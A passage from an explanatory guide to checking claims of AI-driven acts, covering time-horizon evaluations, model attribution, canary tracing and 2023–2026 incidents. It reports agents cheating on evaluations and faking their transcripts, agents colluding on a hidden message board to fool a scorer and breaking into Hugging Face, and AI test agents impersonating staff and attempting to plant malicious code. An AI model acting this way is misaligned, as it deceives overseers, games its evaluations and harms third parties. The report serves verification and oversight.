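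Tests that score tasks separately can also misstate ability. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate operational risk. However, these tests seem more likely to overestimate a system's ability to complete a whole attack alone, because the testers have already done the planning.

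Test results can also overstate a model's real ability when testers tell it whether its answers are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, repeated attempts raised scores by 25 percentage points when McFadyen and colleagues gave models this feedback, but by 9 when they didn't. The feedback distorts results less for hacking, where an intruder can usually see whether a password worked. It matters more for actions whose results take time to appear, such as an attempt to damage equipment or hide from investigators.

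### Three time horizons for one model

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different time horizons from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy to improve its score. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

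The horizon depends on how METR treats those runs. The last column below applies the earlier curve to the 160-hour attack, assuming GPT-5.6 Sol has the same slope as Mythos Preview.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Estimated chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 10% |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 33% |
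| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | At least 61% |

An official could choose the last row to make the claim sound credible, or someone else could choose the first to dismiss it. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The row that leaves out the cheating runs has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and across its interval, the estimated chance of completing the attack ranges from 11% to 97%.

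For a capability check, 11.3 hours is the most useful figure if treated as a rough floor. It comes from METR's standard method, which gives the model no credit for work it didn't do. But it may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. The 270-hour figure is the least useful, because finding the answer to a long software task doesn't show that the model could have done the work.

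When a claim is about hacking, test runs in which the model cheated are still useful evidence, because getting hidden code out of a test environment takes some of the skills an intruder needs. A checker should count these runs as successful break-ins to a test environment, which may have been poorly protected, but shouldn't use them to lengthen the model's time horizon.

Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. A checker who wants more certainty needs someone to read the records of individual runs, because a table of scores doesn't show how the model got them.

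### Corrections a verifier can make

Before calling a claim implausible, a verifier should state how far the claimed act exceeds what systems have done in tests, then allow for the known causes of underestimation. By AISI's figures, the best models had a time horizon of about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so a 20-hour attack looked ten times too long for them. With 50 million tokens, the horizon was 14 hours, and the same attack was only 1.4 times as long. By May 2026, two models had completed The Last Ones, which is about 20 hours long, so a verifier who relied on the tenfold gap at the smaller budget would have been falsely reassured.

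A verifier who wants to say that an act is within an AI agent's reach has to allow for the possibility that the test overstates the agent's ability. The test should match the claimed act in the conditions that affected its difficulty: whether anyone was defending the network, whether the agent had to find its own way in, and whether it had human help.

The best correction is to test the named model again on the claimed act. In the power company case, testers would need the exact version of the model, the tools it supposedly had and a copy of the relevant parts of the network, with people defending it if people were defending the real one. They should run the test with several computing budgets. AISI now does this to find what it calls "minimum informative budgets", and treats a result as meaningful only if extra computing no longer gets the model further. Someone should also check the test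 records for cheating.

Such a test might take less than a day if a suitable range already existed. But building one can take months, as it did for Zero Energy, which is far too long for a decision about emergency powers. It would help to have ranges resembling power companies and other likely targets ready before anyone makes a claim. Testers also need access to the model, which may be impossible to get if the government hasn't identified it or the developer hasn't released it.

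Every test result should have an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues recommend something similar for safety cases, which they say should be reassessed before a developer extends the period of use and lose approval immediately if new evidence undermines them. For a capability check, the margin and the pace of progress give a rough date. The Decoder reports that AISI's horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days at 50 million. At the slower pace, a horizon of two hours would take 14 to 19 months to reach 160 hours. At the faster pace, a horizon of 14 hours would get there in about five or six months.

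The verifier should set the verdict to expire before even the shorter period ends, because a system can occasionally succeed at tasks well beyond its horizon. The verifier should also list events that would end the verdict sooner, such as a new version of the model, better scaffolding or a success on a similar range. In July 2026, a verifier could have written: "No publicly tested model has completed an attack of this length. This verdict expires on 30 September, or earlier if a tester reports a success on a comparable network."

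## When the AI system is unidentified, unreleased or altered

A checker can retest a model only if somebody has named it. A published test result applies to one version of a model, run with particular tools and a particular computing budget, but the government in the invented case has said only that "an AI system" escaped. The checker therefore has to estimate how capable the system could be and try to find out which one it was.

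Companies often don't identify the model even when they admit to an incident. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that specialises in AI, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger had 59 incidents by 30 October 2026. Companies had revealed the exact model and version in 12% of them, or about seven, and had fully explained the root cause in 24%. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject, and its staff presumably decided what counted as full disclosure. But even if the true figure for model and version were three times as high, someone checking a claim would usually not know the version.

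Manifold also found that companies had not fully revealed 92% of the "core details" of the agents' set-ups, such as reasoning settings and system prompts (the standing instructions an agent works under). The companies took a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to publish anything. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about half in 70 days, so a checker should compare a newly disclosed act with the models that existed when the act happened.

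### The agents on Epoch's website

In October 2026, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, the research group behind the FrontierMath problems, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events, which involved the safety research company Trajectory Labs, and reports that nobody accessed private data.

TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* gives more detail. Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that don't exist, and had repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began looking for administrators' passwords and evaluation logs. Epoch noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to an address Epoch had planted on the site. Trajectory Labs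 discovered this from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

Trajectory Labs said that the agents were running Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch, the victim, studies AI models professionally but had to rely on someone else for the model's name, and it did not verify the claim independently. The Russian site AndreyEx therefore recommends saying that the agents used Argon "according to Trajectory Labs". The company had little obvious reason to lie, since it published the name while admitting its own mistakes. According to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, a Chinese news report, these included experimenting without Epoch's consent and relying too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards.

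Confirming which model was involved matters little for judging whether the event was possible, because many tested systems can probe a website or pretend to be an employee. The model's identity becomes important when an act is close to the limit of what any tested system can do, because only a few systems could have done it.

Victims may try to identify an AI system by how sophisticated its attack was. Satter (2026), in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, quotes Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue, who said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. That suspicion was correct, but Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Satter that breaches of this sort were possible with technology available well beyond those developers, and that his own company didn't need the latest models. A sophisticated attack shows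 that the attacker had at least a certain level of skill, but many suspects may have that much.

### A developer's unreleased model

The escape in the invented announcement began inside an AI company, so the system may well be one that the company hasn't released. METR saw four companies' internal models in early 2026, but outsiders usually have results only for older ones. The trend in time horizons gives a rough idea of how much better an unreleased model could be. If it is m months ahead of the best tested model, and horizons double every D months, then:

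h_unreleased = h_tested × 2^(m/D)

With a lead of six months and a doubling time of four, the horizon is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as long. Suppose that the best tested model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the earlier assumption for GPT-6 Astra. The unreleased model's horizon would be about 113 hours, and METR's curve, with the slope used before, would put its chance of completing the 160-hour attack at 43% instead of 24%. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

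| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in six months | New horizon | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Close to METR's results for software tasks | 2.8 times | 113 hours | 43% |
| 3 months | Slowest of AISI's recent estimates at 2.5 million tokens | 4 times | 160 hours | 50% |
| 1.5 months | Middle of AISI's recent estimates at 50 million tokens | 16 times | 640 hours | 76% |

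The last row is the least reliable, because it assumes that a burst of very fast progress lasts six months and applies AISI's growth rate to a horizon measured on METR's tasks. It is still useful as a stress test, because an act that would be far out of reach even at that rate is probably beyond an unreleased model.

The six-month lead is also a guess. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attempting a hacking exercise in January 2026, about a month before its release. Six months would overstate the lead for a model like that, but a developer may also hold back a strong model, and the public record becomes more outdated the longer it does so. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns,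 even though the company said the model had made leaps in completing tasks.

Release dates can also mislead. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after Argon, and thezvi, in *AI #192*, thought it looked like a large leap, although nobody outside Google could use it yet. At a four-month doubling time, two weeks of progress should lengthen a horizon by only about 8%. Either Google's progress came in a jump or its developers had been working on the stronger model for some time. Either way, a checker who had estimated Google's unreleased ability from Argon's results and the two-week gap would have guessed too low. The trend gives a reasonable central estimate but no firm upper limit. The developer's own test results for the unreleased model would be much better evidence.

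### An altered open-weight model

Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing requests and to hack better. Outsiders won't have tested the altered version, but they can test the original. Several organisations have also estimated how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Independent estimates are similar, with Epoch putting the overall lag at about four months and AISI putting two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

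The same formula works for a lag if m is negative. With a four-month doubling time, a model four months behind has half the leader's horizon, and a model seven months behind has about 30% of it. If the leader's horizon is 40 hours, models four to seven months behind have horizons of 12 to 20 hours and a 10% to 15% chance of completing the 160-hour attack.

Altering a model could raise these figures. Judging by Air and colleagues' self-copying tests, removing the refusals alone might nearly triple Qwen3.5-122B's success rate. Better scaffolding and further training could add more, and it's hard to predict how much. Unless testers have fine-tuned the model for the kind of act in question, a cautious checker should assume that alteration can make up for the whole lag.

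The lag also helps to check whether a claim is plausible for its date. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a weakly defended network, in April 2026. On AISI's estimate, an open-weight model would be able to do the same sometime between August and November. GPT-6 Astra, which began reaching customers in September, solved the better protected Zero Energy network. With the same lag, open-weight models would solve it between January and April 2027. A claim in December 2026 that an altered open-weight model had taken over a poorly defended company would therefore be plausible, but the same claim about a well-protected company would be somewhat early. These dates would be earlier if the lag shrank, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs.

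### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a system as capable as the original was at the time. If the developer knows which model was stolen, that model's test results give the best bound available for any unidentified system. The relevant results are again from tests without safeguards, especially as a thief can train the copy to stop refusing requests. Further training may improve the copy, but the thief doesn't get the developer's later models. The same bound applies to an AI system that takes its own weights out of the company, as in the invented announcement.

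The bound is much weaker if nobody noticed the theft. The stolen model could then be the best one at any developer with poor security, and the checker would again have to estimate what unreleased models can do. Two recent security failures make an unnoticed theft easier to imagine, although the reports of them don't mention stolen weights. In *AI #192*, thezvi reports that red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, got into Anthropic's internal Slack through flaws in third-party software, and in *AI #190* that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug.

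Developers can help confirm or rule out a theft. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, so copying it out should leave signs in the network records, unless somebody carried it out on a drive. If investigators recover a running copy, the developer can compare its parameters with those of its own models. Further training changes the parameters, but the developer can usually still recognise them.

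### A secret state project

A government could also blame a secret laboratory run by a foreign intelligence service. No outsider would have tested that laboratory's models, so almost any act might seem possible, but outsiders can still estimate how far ahead the laboratory would have to be. The formula for how long a horizon takes to reach a given length, D × log2(k), also gives this lead. If the best known horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months, the laboratory would need to be eight months ahead to have an even chance of carrying out the 160-hour attack. For an act that would take a skilled person 1,000 hours, about half a working year, it would need to be nearly 19 months ahead.

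An eight-month lead is conceivable, but a 19-month lead is hard to believe because the project would have had to outpace every commercial developer without anyone noticing the people it hired or the chips it used.

Computing power gives a second bound, because training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes leaked remarks to investors by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 in the year for all Chinese AI companies. A secret project the size Liang wanted would use 27% of those chips, and companies already short of them would probably notice.

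The chip figures give only a loose bound, though. Liang was explaining his company's position to investors and had a reason to emphasise the shortage. Huawei also isn't the only source of chips. Transformer, citing the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot almost certainly trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips it had smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. An American state project wouldn't face the same shortage.

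A checker also has no good way to estimate from a state's chip supply how capable its AI could be. The leading closed models of 2026 lack public estimates of the computing used to train them, so a checker can't say how many chips it took to produce something like GPT-6 Astra, and the number needed falls as training methods improve. A shortage of chips is therefore a reason to doubt that a state is far ahead of the leading companies, but chip counts can't rule out that a well-supplied state has matched them. Chip supply also doesn't limit a state in this way if it uses open or stolen weights, because someone else has already done the training.

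A checker should record a claim about a secret state system as unsettled unless the system would have to be absurdly far ahead of known ones. The government would then have to make its case with logs, recovered files and damaged equipment.

### Asking developers to search their records

A checker can narrow down which AI system was involved by sending developers the times, network addresses and distinctive text from an attack and asking them to look for a match. Sometimes developers find incidents by reviewing their own records first. thezvi's *What Also Happened* quotes OpenAI as saying that a review of its models' activity led it to notify dozens of third parties.

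A developer's reply that nothing matches is evidence, but not very strong, because its review can miss incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (The Blaze, *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, 2026). It found three incidents, spread across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that this review had missed, The Indian Express reports, so the review caught at most three quarters of the incidents.

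Suppose that a checker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain developer's system carried out an attack, and that the developer's search would find 75% of real matches. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to:

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.2

A 20% chance is too high to rule out the developer. A second search by people who didn't take part in the first would help.

A developer that has said nothing may already know that the system is its own. Agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

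Without the developer's records, outside investigators often can't confirm their suspicions. The research group Transluce found signs that agents had tried and apparently failed to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. The Associated Press reports that they were consistent with activity Transluce had recently attributed to OpenAI's agents, but that Transluce couldn't confidently link the attempts to the company.

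### Tracing an agent through what it reads

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a more systematic way to connect an agent to the account behind it. The victim sees what the agent does but not which model it uses. The vendor, meaning the company that hosts the model, sees the text going in and out but not what the agent then does. The proposal connects the two by means of canaries, distinctive signals that somebody plants for the agent to read:

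1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, secretly chooses several canaries and puts them in material that the agent is likely to read.
2. It notes when the agent reads them.
3. It sends the canaries and a narrow time window to the vendors.
4. Each vendor searches its logs for model calls that contain enough of the canaries, and identifies the account that made them.

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as a made-up reference number, that should appear word for word in the vendor's log. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide. An operator who is trying to hide could run software that rewrites everything before the model sees it. For those cases, the researchers use properties that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. If the software strips these out, the agent can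 no longer do its job well.

Canaries of this second kind can turn up by chance, so the method uses several of them and a short time window. Suppose a given canary would appear by chance in one session in a thousand, and a vendor handled a million sessions in the window. A search for one canary would produce about a thousand false matches. If the canaries are independent, a search for sessions containing two would produce about one false match, and a search for sessions containing three would almost never produce any.

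The method would have suited the incident at Epoch, because its staff controlled one side of a conversation with the agents. They could have put a unique code in a reply on the hotline and asked Google to search for it. A match would have confirmed that a Gemini model was reading the messages, without anyone relying on Trajectory Labs. The method is harder to use after an attack has ended, because the agent is no longer reading anything new. Investigators could still try searching for unusual file names or phrases that the agent must have read during the attack.

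Even a successful trace identifies only an account, and the account holder may not have directed the attack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes testers who put malicious instructions in an email and got Microsoft's Copilot agent to reveal sensitive information without its user's knowledge. Tracing that agent would have led to the user, who was the victim of the attack.

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, and cases where the vendor colludes with the operator. That leaves out most altered open-weight models, stolen weights and secret state projects. It also leaves out the copies in the invented announcement, which supposedly run from their own weights on computers abroad. If a vendor found a canary from the power company's network in its logs, at least part of the government's story would be wrong, because the agent would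 have been relying on a model that the vendor could switch off.

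## Real claims compared with the test results of their time

Five claims made between 2023 and 2026 show how a capability check would have worked on real cases. In each case, someone claimed that an AI system had done something alarming, and more evidence came out later. Nobody seems to have published a formal check while the claims were new, so the verdicts have to be reconstructed from the test results that were public then. Hindsight probably makes these verdicts a little better than ones reached at the time would have been.

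### The drone that turned on its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator could veto each strike. Hamilton said that the AI system controlling the drone learned that the vetoes kept it from earning points, and killed the operator. When its trainers took points away for that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The society included the story in an online summary of the conference, and news outlets soon repeated it.

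Hamilton was describing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible. Such systems had been exploiting badly designed scoring rules for years. In 2016, OpenAI described one it had trained on a boat-racing game. The system scored more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly than by racing, so it never finished the course. Test results for GPT-4, the best-known AI model of the day, were the wrong ones for checking this claim. They showed that GPT-4 was poor at acting alone, with ARC Evals, which later became METR, judging an early version ineffective at replicating itself.

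Hamilton's drone would have needed only a simulation in which it could hit the operator and the tower, a scoring rule that rewarded only destroyed missile sites, and enough practice to discover that attacking the operator or tower could raise its score. A competent student could build such a system. The story would therefore have passed a capability check, but it was false. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society that he had misspoken and that the drone was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

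He was right about that, so no test result could have exposed the mistake. Asking who had run the simulation, when, and with what software might have exposed it in a day. The story also contained a clue, because somebody would have had to write the operator into the simulation as a possible target, which is odd unless you want to see whether the drone will attack the operator.

### Anthropic's report of a spying campaign

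On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It said that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It said the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

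Because people chose the targets and approved the main steps, this was human misuse of an AI system and not a claimed AI act in the strict sense. But the 80% to 90% figure is a claim about ability, and test results can be compared with it. The longest time horizon METR had published by then was GPT-5's, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. For a break-in that would take a skilled person 20 hours, METR's curve gives GPT-5 about a 14% chance, assuming the slope used earlier for Mythos Preview. A checker could have said that a model of that generation would usually fail to finish such a job alone, but might do most of it with a person correcting it now and then. (At 14%, thirty attempts would produce about four successes even without help. That fits "a small number" rather well, but the inputs are too rough for the fit to mean much.)

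Several security researchers doubted the report. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group questioned the claimed capabilities, asking why attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everyone else. Kevin Beaumont raised the problem of verification. He complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder.

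Later tests weaken Tentler's objection. Claude Opus 4, which was on sale before the campaign, broke into every server in the self-copying tests by Air and colleagues, though the servers were poorly protected. Five months after Anthropic's report, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a whole company network without help. Given these results, the claim that a model did most of the work in late 2025 no longer seems strange.

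Beaumont's objection still stands. Tests of other models on other networks can't show what happened in September 2025, and no outsider seems to have published an account of the campaign based on Anthropic's records. The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. If an agent runs a thousand scans and a person makes five decisions, the agent has carried out more than 99% of the actions, but the attack might have failed without those decisions. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secret information that was in fact public, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A person who catches such mistakes between stages can make success much more likely while doing very little of the work.

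Anthropic also corrected the report within a day or so, changing thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. A checker who had used the first figure to estimate the attackers' computing power would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### What Hugging Face could show on 16 July

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Over a weekend, the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets.

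The main evidence was a log of more than 17,000 events. The intruder had carried out many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived computing environments, using software that looked like a tool for security research. Hugging Face had its own AI agents reconstruct the timeline from the log, which took hours instead of the usual days.

This was good evidence that software, not a person at a keyboard, was carrying out the attack. It was weaker evidence that nobody was in charge, because a victim's log records what an intruder did, not who directed it. Someone could have picked the target, started the agents and left them to run unattended. Hugging Face didn't know which model the agents used. Its disclosure named only two possibilities, a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Both involve a human attacker. When Axios' *Hugging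 Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported the story four days later, the company had still not publicly attributed the attack.

A capability check on 16 July would have worked fairly well. By then, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had each completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, undefended company network. The claim that an AI system had broken into a company was therefore close to published results, though no test showed whether an agent could get past a technology company's monitoring. Hugging Face had the records, had reported the attack to the police and had little to gain from an embarrassing admission. It would have been fair to judge the claim plausible and probably true.

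The check might also have helped identify the model. By AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, they would not match Mythos Preview's result until August at the earliest, so an unaided attack by an open-weight model in July would have been slightly early. This is only weak evidence for a closed model, because some engineers thought widely available technology was good enough for the attack.

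On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own and had been taking part in an internal test of hacking ability. Hugging Face had been right that the attack was autonomous, and it was more autonomous than Hugging Face could tell from the log, because no outsider had directed the agents.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their report on 26 August. The report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

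The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a message board where agents could ask each other for help. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July.

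At first the agents mostly asked questions, but before long they were running joint projects to fool the software that would score their work. They had already found a way to produce the right flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. One agent handed out about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents were taking part. Most of them wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

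The two sets of records support each other. Hugging Face reported that the intrusion happened on a weekend, and the agents' transcripts date the attack to 11 and 12 July, a Saturday and Sunday. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, identifies the main model as an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Neither of the possibilities in Hugging Face's disclosure was correct.

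OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They didn't examine how far the security breach went or how well OpenAI handled it. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The exact counts therefore deserve some caution, but mistakes in classifying messages wouldn't reduce the count of 1,200 agents to just a few.

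The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In more than 7% of them, agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands. The examples the investigators found were small and easy to notice, and the agents were nearly always trying to fool the scorer, not people. But anyone who uses an agent's transcript to verify a claimed AI act has a reason to compare it with records the agent couldn't reach.

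### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Cotra later described five things she had got wrong before the investigation began. She knew that several models were involved, but assumed that either a few agents had broken out separately or one agent had started some helpers. She had read that agents were leaving each other notes and thought this might be a garbled account of something ordinary. She expected the agents to be trying to steal the answers. She was also surprised that agents would risk failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and that they went to such lengths to alter their transcripts.

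The five concern how many agents took part, how closely they cooperated, what their goals were and what they were willing to do, rather than how well a single agent can hack. The last two are matters of propensity, which capability evaluations mostly don't measure. Cooperation is an ability, but most of these evaluations can't detect it because they run one agent at a time. METR had forecast in May that rogue deployments would become much more robust within months, so Cotra did not underrate AI agents in general. She had admitted earlier in the year that she had underestimated what they could do.

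Her list is one person's recollection, and it doesn't prove that the agents' individual skill had stayed at the level shown by public tests. The investigators didn't measure that skill, and the public had no test results for the main model. Still, a checker who knew every agent's exact hacking score would have been just as surprised by the message board.

Some arithmetic shows how much cooperation can matter. Suppose that an attack has k steps and that an agent has a probability p of finding out how to do each one. An agent working alone completes the attack with probability p^k. If n agents tell each other everything, the group needs only one of them to solve each step, so its chance is:

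[1 − (1 − p)^n]^k

If a task has five steps and a lone agent has a 10% chance at each, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If a hundred agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.1%. If they share what they find, the chance is more than 99.9%.

The formula exaggerates, because it assumes that a failed attempt never alerts a defender and that the agents' attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model aren't independent. Still, something like this happened in July. Greenblatt reports that one agent worked out how to get data from Hugging Face, and that within hours hundreds of others were using its method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached some milestones together that none could have reached alone.

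Propensity also changed when agents interacted with one another. Even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board. Of those that did, about 58% joined the attack. A tester who ran a few dozen of these agents one at a time, on tasks they could solve, might have seen nothing unusual.

Suppose somebody had claimed on 16 July that 1,200 AI agents had set up a secret message board and that 700 of them had attacked another company to cheat in an exam. A careful checker would have found no test of cooperation on that scale and correctly recorded that part of the claim as untested. The break-in itself was within the agents' capabilities, so the test results gave no reason to call the claim implausible.

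### AISI's own tests

Four days after OpenAI's admission, agents that the British government's AISI was testing began to do something similar on a smaller scale. Between 25 and 28 July, they took the 19 unauthorised actions described earlier, in 10 of 122 runs. The most serious was the attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The claim came from AISI itself, which admitted in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it "did not anticipate" the extent and severity of the behaviour.

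AISI had better information about the models' abilities than almost anyone outside the companies that made them. It knew that they could write malicious code, and any recent model can easily write a convincing message from an invented person. From a capability check, AISI would have concluded that every part of the incident was possible. But it lacked a good estimate of whether agents would do these things to real people without being asked. It had allowed internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. OpenAI's admission was a fairly strong hint that it should revisit that judgement, and AISI says that it didn't do so quickly enough.

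The behaviour varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs. By the rule for a string of failures, their true rate as a group could still be up to about 7%.

The small numbers make these rates rough, and they are rougher still because the runs weren't independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. So agents from a different developer, in a different organisation's test, had also begun to cooperate without permission. This makes the events at OpenAI seem less likely to be peculiar to one company's model.

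In both incidents, AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. Impossible tasks seem to make agents more likely to break rules, though in other AISI runs the agent had everything it needed and misbehaved anyway. When someone claims that an agent went out of control, it's worth asking what the agent was working on and whether the task was possible.

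This incident was easier to confirm than the other cases because AISI had the full transcripts. GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, also confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service, and the maintainer who refused the code had seen the attempt firsthand. But AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought that everything was part of the exercise. An official who described the event as an AI deliberately deceiving the public would therefore be going beyond the evidence.

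### The American outages of November 2026

Three large American computer systems failed within five days in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services went down on Thursday the 12th. On Friday, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped flights from taking off nationwide. On Monday, customers of the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments and online accounts. That evening, the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on Fox News that AI was probably to blame.

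Mullin was repeating a theory he had heard from someone in the technology industry, whom he didn't name. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) quotes him at length. In the theory, programs that write and repair their own code keep changing things, each change has effects elsewhere, and older systems can't keep up. In the same interview, he said with "98% certainty" that there had been no cyberattack, and called the failures unrelated.

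Mullin's quoted words describe ordinary software tools causing ordinary breakages, only faster. They don't describe an attack or an AI system acting on its own, though many people heard that claim. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, a Fortune article (Lichtenberg, 2026), reported the interview accurately, but another headline on the page said bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI".

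A capability check would have been little use for either version of the claim. If the claim was that AI-written code had broken something, no test was needed, because companies use AI to write code every day and some of it has bugs. If the claim was that a rogue AI system had attacked all three organisations, the check could have given only partial evidence. Models had taken over small, undefended simulated networks, and one had completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Nobody had tested anything like simultaneous attacks on a national air traffic network, a bank and Microsoft, so the verdict would have been "untested".

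Mullin's statements had changed over the weekend. On the day of the ground stop, he said that nothing yet indicated a cyberattack or rogue AI and that the failure appeared to be mechanical, according to The Tribune's *No evidence of cyberattack or rogue AI in FAA outage*. He also called the failure a national emergency and used it to argue that Congress should pay for a new air traffic control system. By Monday there had been more outages and he had talked to his contact, but he cited no new technical evidence.

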